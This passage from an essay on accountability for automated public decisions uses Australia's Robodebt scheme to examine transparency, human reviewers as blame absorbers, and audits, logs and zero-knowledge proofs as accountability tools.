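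Lawyers and courts ended the Robodebt scheme. In September 2019 the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior lawyers, advised that aspects of income averaging did not comply with social security law. In November the government announced that it would stop raising debts based solely on averaged income. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful around the same time, according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The government repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

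The simplicity of the rule did help its critics. They could compare averaging with the words of the statute and construct examples like the student's without seeing any code. If a learned model had produced the same debts, they would have had to infer the fault from a large number of wrong debts. But most of the people who could explain the fault had no power to correct it, and some of those who had the power relied on officials who concealed the fault.

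The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that departments explain automated decisions in plain language and make their rules and algorithms available to independent experts. It also recommended giving affected people a clear way to seek review, and asked the government to consider a body with the power to monitor and audit automated systems.

### Understanding without power

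Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford argue in *Seeing without Knowing* (2018) that people who call for transparency tend to assume that seeing a system leads to understanding it, and that understanding it leads to control. They list ten ways this can go wrong. One, which fits Robodebt after 2016 well, is that exposure achieves little against people who have nothing to fear from it and may simply make the public cynical.

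They also object that transparency can leave individuals to find, interpret and act on the information by themselves. Robodebt placed a similar burden on welfare recipients, who had to disprove debts going back up to five years, although the department's website had told them to keep payslips for only six months. A clearer explanation of averaging would have helped the student understand what evidence she needed, but it would not have helped her get a payslip from an employer that had closed.

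Danaher's second objection to human review is that it would replace rule by incomprehensible algorithms with rule by the experts who can understand the systems, the "epistocracy" that Estlund opposed. Even if a legislature allows only interpretable systems, Danaher argues, ordinary citizens won't have the background to examine them and will rely on experts to explain how they work. Judges will rely on experts too, and few people will feel confident enough to challenge what those experts tell them.

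Danaher accepts the obvious objection that people already depend on experts, from tax accountants to medical witnesses. But he sees this dependence as a compromise that people should escape if they can, and he worries that data mining will widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

The objection is strongest for systems that only specialists can interpret. It is much weaker for a short points list, because the café owner can add up her own score. She would still need a statistician to check whether high deductions predict evasion, but she could find one outside the tax authority if the authority published its list and its evidence. Finding the flaw in Robodebt's averaging took no specialist training, and recipients mostly needed lawyers to turn that flaw into a successful claim.

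Danaher also considers giving every citizen a personal AI assistant to help them understand the systems that affect them. He doubts it would help much, because large organisations would keep the best data and citizens would have to trust whoever built the assistants. Caputo, writing ten years later, is more hopeful. He thinks general-purpose AI could translate technical material for courts and the public and let them query large records at much lower cost. People would then depend less on an agency's own experts, but more on the companies that supply the AI.

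### When the reviewer takes the blame

An organisation can also appear accountable by holding the wrong person responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this a "moral crumple zone" in a 2019 article of the same name. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In an automated system, the nearest human operator may absorb the blame and protect the technology and the company behind it, even if she had little control over what happened.

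One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape, but a light on the control panel led the operators to believe it had closed. The light showed only that the system had sent the signal to close. Early accounts blamed the operators, although the designers had built a misleading panel.

A bank could do the same to a loan officer. If she rushes through 200 files a day and signs a refusal that turns out to be wrong, the record will contain her name but probably not that of the manager who set her workload. A readable score might make her position worse, because the bank could argue that the reasons were on her screen and she should have noticed the mistake.

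Officials can also shift blame onto the system. Caputo warns that they may use an opaque system to disguise a political choice as a technical result, then blame a system error when people object. Official advice seems to have protected Kentucky's bail judges from blame in a similar way. Who escapes blame may depend more on who has power in the organisation than on how well anyone understands the system.

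Ben Green argues that laws requiring human oversight can make this worse. His 2022 review *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, which Crick cites, concludes that such policies "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government" (quoted in Wilson, Swana and colleagues, *Humanwashing*, 2026). An agency can buy a poor tool, add a reviewer who seldom catches its mistakes, and cite the reviewer as proof that the tool is safe.

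Green proposes moving responsibility from the reviewer to the institution. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one for that decision at all. If it planned to rely on human oversight, it would have to produce evidence that this kind of oversight works. The public could then examine the justification, and the agency could go ahead only after a democratic process approved it.

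Green's proposal would have required Human Services to show in advance that Robodebt's averaging identified real debts. The 2015 pilot suggested that it often would not. Robodebt did face a form of institutional review, because Cabinet had to approve it, but officials won that approval by leaving out the crucial fact. Public review would have made the omission riskier. The department consulted no outside groups with an interest in welfare, and any of them might have asked how the software turned a yearly income into fortnightly amounts. The proposal therefore works much better if outsiders can read the rule, or at least test it.

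### Could a model be more open than an official?

So far, the comparison has been between interpretable and opaque systems. Caputo instead compares AI systems with the human officials they might replace, and this comparison provides the strongest case for interpretability.

When a claims examiner refuses someone a disability benefit, a court can read her written reasons but cannot check whether they were her real ones. She may not know herself. Psychologists have found that people often cannot accurately report what influenced their judgments. Administrative law deals with this by requiring records, reasons and replies to objections. Caputo argues that this makes officials accountable for what they say they did, and that experienced officials learn to write reasons that will survive review, whatever their actual thinking was.

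The paperwork also takes a lot of time and work. Caputo describes a recent change to a single number in the US standard for fine-particle air pollution. The change took three years, drew 700,000 public comments and needed a 200-page preamble, although the document was supposed to contain a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose.

Researchers can examine a model's internals in ways they cannot examine an official's brain. If their methods improve enough, Caputo suggests, they might detect internal activity associated with deception, or find out whether a model had really considered an alternative that a member of the public proposed. Judges could check that qualified people had done this work properly, much as they now check whether an agency has done the right scientific analysis. If this proved reliable, governments could drop some of the procedures they adopted because nobody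 could inspect officials' reasoning.

Models already have a simpler advantage over human examiners. An auditor can change a claimant's surname and rerun the case through a model, but she cannot make a human examiner forget the first file. Caputo recommends a check like this, in which auditors test claims about what drove a decision by looking at how the system behaves in similar cases.

Caputo calls the prospect of inspecting a model's reasoning speculative and acknowledges that current techniques give limited insight into large models. The evidence on targeted repairs and written reasoning supports his caution. Still, his comparison of models with officials is a fair challenge to anyone who objects to an opaque model but accepts an equally opaque official. Someone who has lost a benefit may be more likely to discover a bad reason for the decision if it came from a model that auditors can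 test than if it came from an examiner who left only notes.

His argument applies less to cases like Robodebt, where the calculation was already understood. The Royal Commission needed to find out why officials had left averaging out of the Cabinet proposal and who knew that it was unlawful. It obtained more than 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses to do so. Better tools for inspecting a model would not have answered those questions.

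### Accountability without interpretability

Some ways of holding an organisation to account work whether or not anyone can read its model. The most basic is a log of the input, the output, the version of the system, and what each person did and when. The version matters because an agency that has since updated its model may be unable to reproduce the café owner's 0.83. Caputo proposes a "Model and System Dossier" that would also document a system's purpose, testing and monitoring.

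A log can prove that no employee acted between a fraud flag and a driver's suspension. It can also reveal that an official approves files faster than anyone could read them, and so isn't checking them. But it cannot prove that she thought carefully about a file she kept open for ten minutes, and it is of little use to a forum that never sees it. After Robodebt, the Royal Commission recommended that departments be legally required to help the Ombudsman's investigations, and that the Ombudsman keep a log of communications with them.

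An outcome audit compares a system's decisions with the truth. Suppose an auditor picks 400 Robodebt cases at random, gets the payslips and finds that 240 of the debts are wrong. She can estimate that about 60% of all the debts are wrong, give or take five percentage points, without knowing how the software produced them. That estimate would be enough to justify suspending the scheme, but it would not establish which of the other debts were wrong or who had known about the problem.

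Auditors also need a right answer to compare the decision with. They can calculate the student's true debt from her payslips and the law, but no later fact can settle whether a driver with low ratings deserved to lose his account. An auditor could still check whether drivers from one ethnic group lost their accounts more often. If they did, she would have to decide whether the difference reflected their driving or their customers' prejudice.

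Joshua Kroll and colleagues (2017) describe a more technical method in *Accountable Algorithms*. It lets an organisation prove that it applied one rule to everyone without revealing the rule. A tax authority could use it as follows:

1. Before the tax year, the authority publishes a "commitment", a short code calculated from its selection rule and a secret random number. The code reveals nothing about the rule, but the authority cannot later produce a different rule that matches it.
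2. For each taxpayer, it makes a similar commitment to the data in the return.
3. It publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that lets anyone confirm that the committed rule, applied to the committed data, gives the announced result. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the data.
4. If a court wants to inspect the rule, the authority hands it over and the court checks that it matches the original code.

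The café owner would then know that no official had invented a special rule for her after seeing her tax return, and the authority could still keep the rule secret from evaders. The method works in principle for a learned model as well as a points list, although proofs for large models take far more computing. Kroll and colleagues argue that publishing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability, partly because readers cannot easily tell whether the published code produced a given decision.

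Such a proof does not show that the data are true. It also does not show that the rule is fair or lawful, unless someone has defined fairness or lawfulness as a precise property that the authority can also prove. Robodebt could have passed the basic test, because averaging the student's income in the same way as everyone else's would have been consistent but still wrong.

Appeals can correct an individual decision using evidence the system never had. The student can bring her payslips to a tribunal, which can cancel the debt without examining any software. But an appeal helps only the person who brings it, and the department can keep applying the same rule to everyone else. The Royal Commission recommended that the welfare agency identify tribunal cases that raise important legal questions and bring them to senior officials' attention. It also wanted the tribunal's successor to publish significant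 cases so that lawyers for later students could find them.

Liability makes an organisation pay for harm, which gives it a reason to look for faults before anyone complains. A court can order compensation without following every step of a model's calculation, but claimants usually have to prove that the system caused their loss, which is harder if the company holds the records. The EU proposed an AI liability directive and then withdrew it. Wilson and colleagues report that critics thought the proposal left claimants with too heavy a burden of proof. It also excluded systems in which a human played a role, which would have given companies another reason to add a nominal human reviewer.

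A payment doesn't necessarily produce an explanation either. The Australian government used public funds to settle the Robodebt class action on the day the trial was due to start, so its officials did not have to defend the scheme at that trial.

The explanation came later, from the Royal Commission and the National Anti-Corruption Commission. The anti-corruption commission found that two of the six people it investigated had engaged in serious corrupt conduct and that the other four had not. It referred neither of the two for prosecution because it lacked enough admissible evidence to prove an offence. Both had made important admissions during the investigation, but the law bars prosecutors from using those admissions in a criminal trial.
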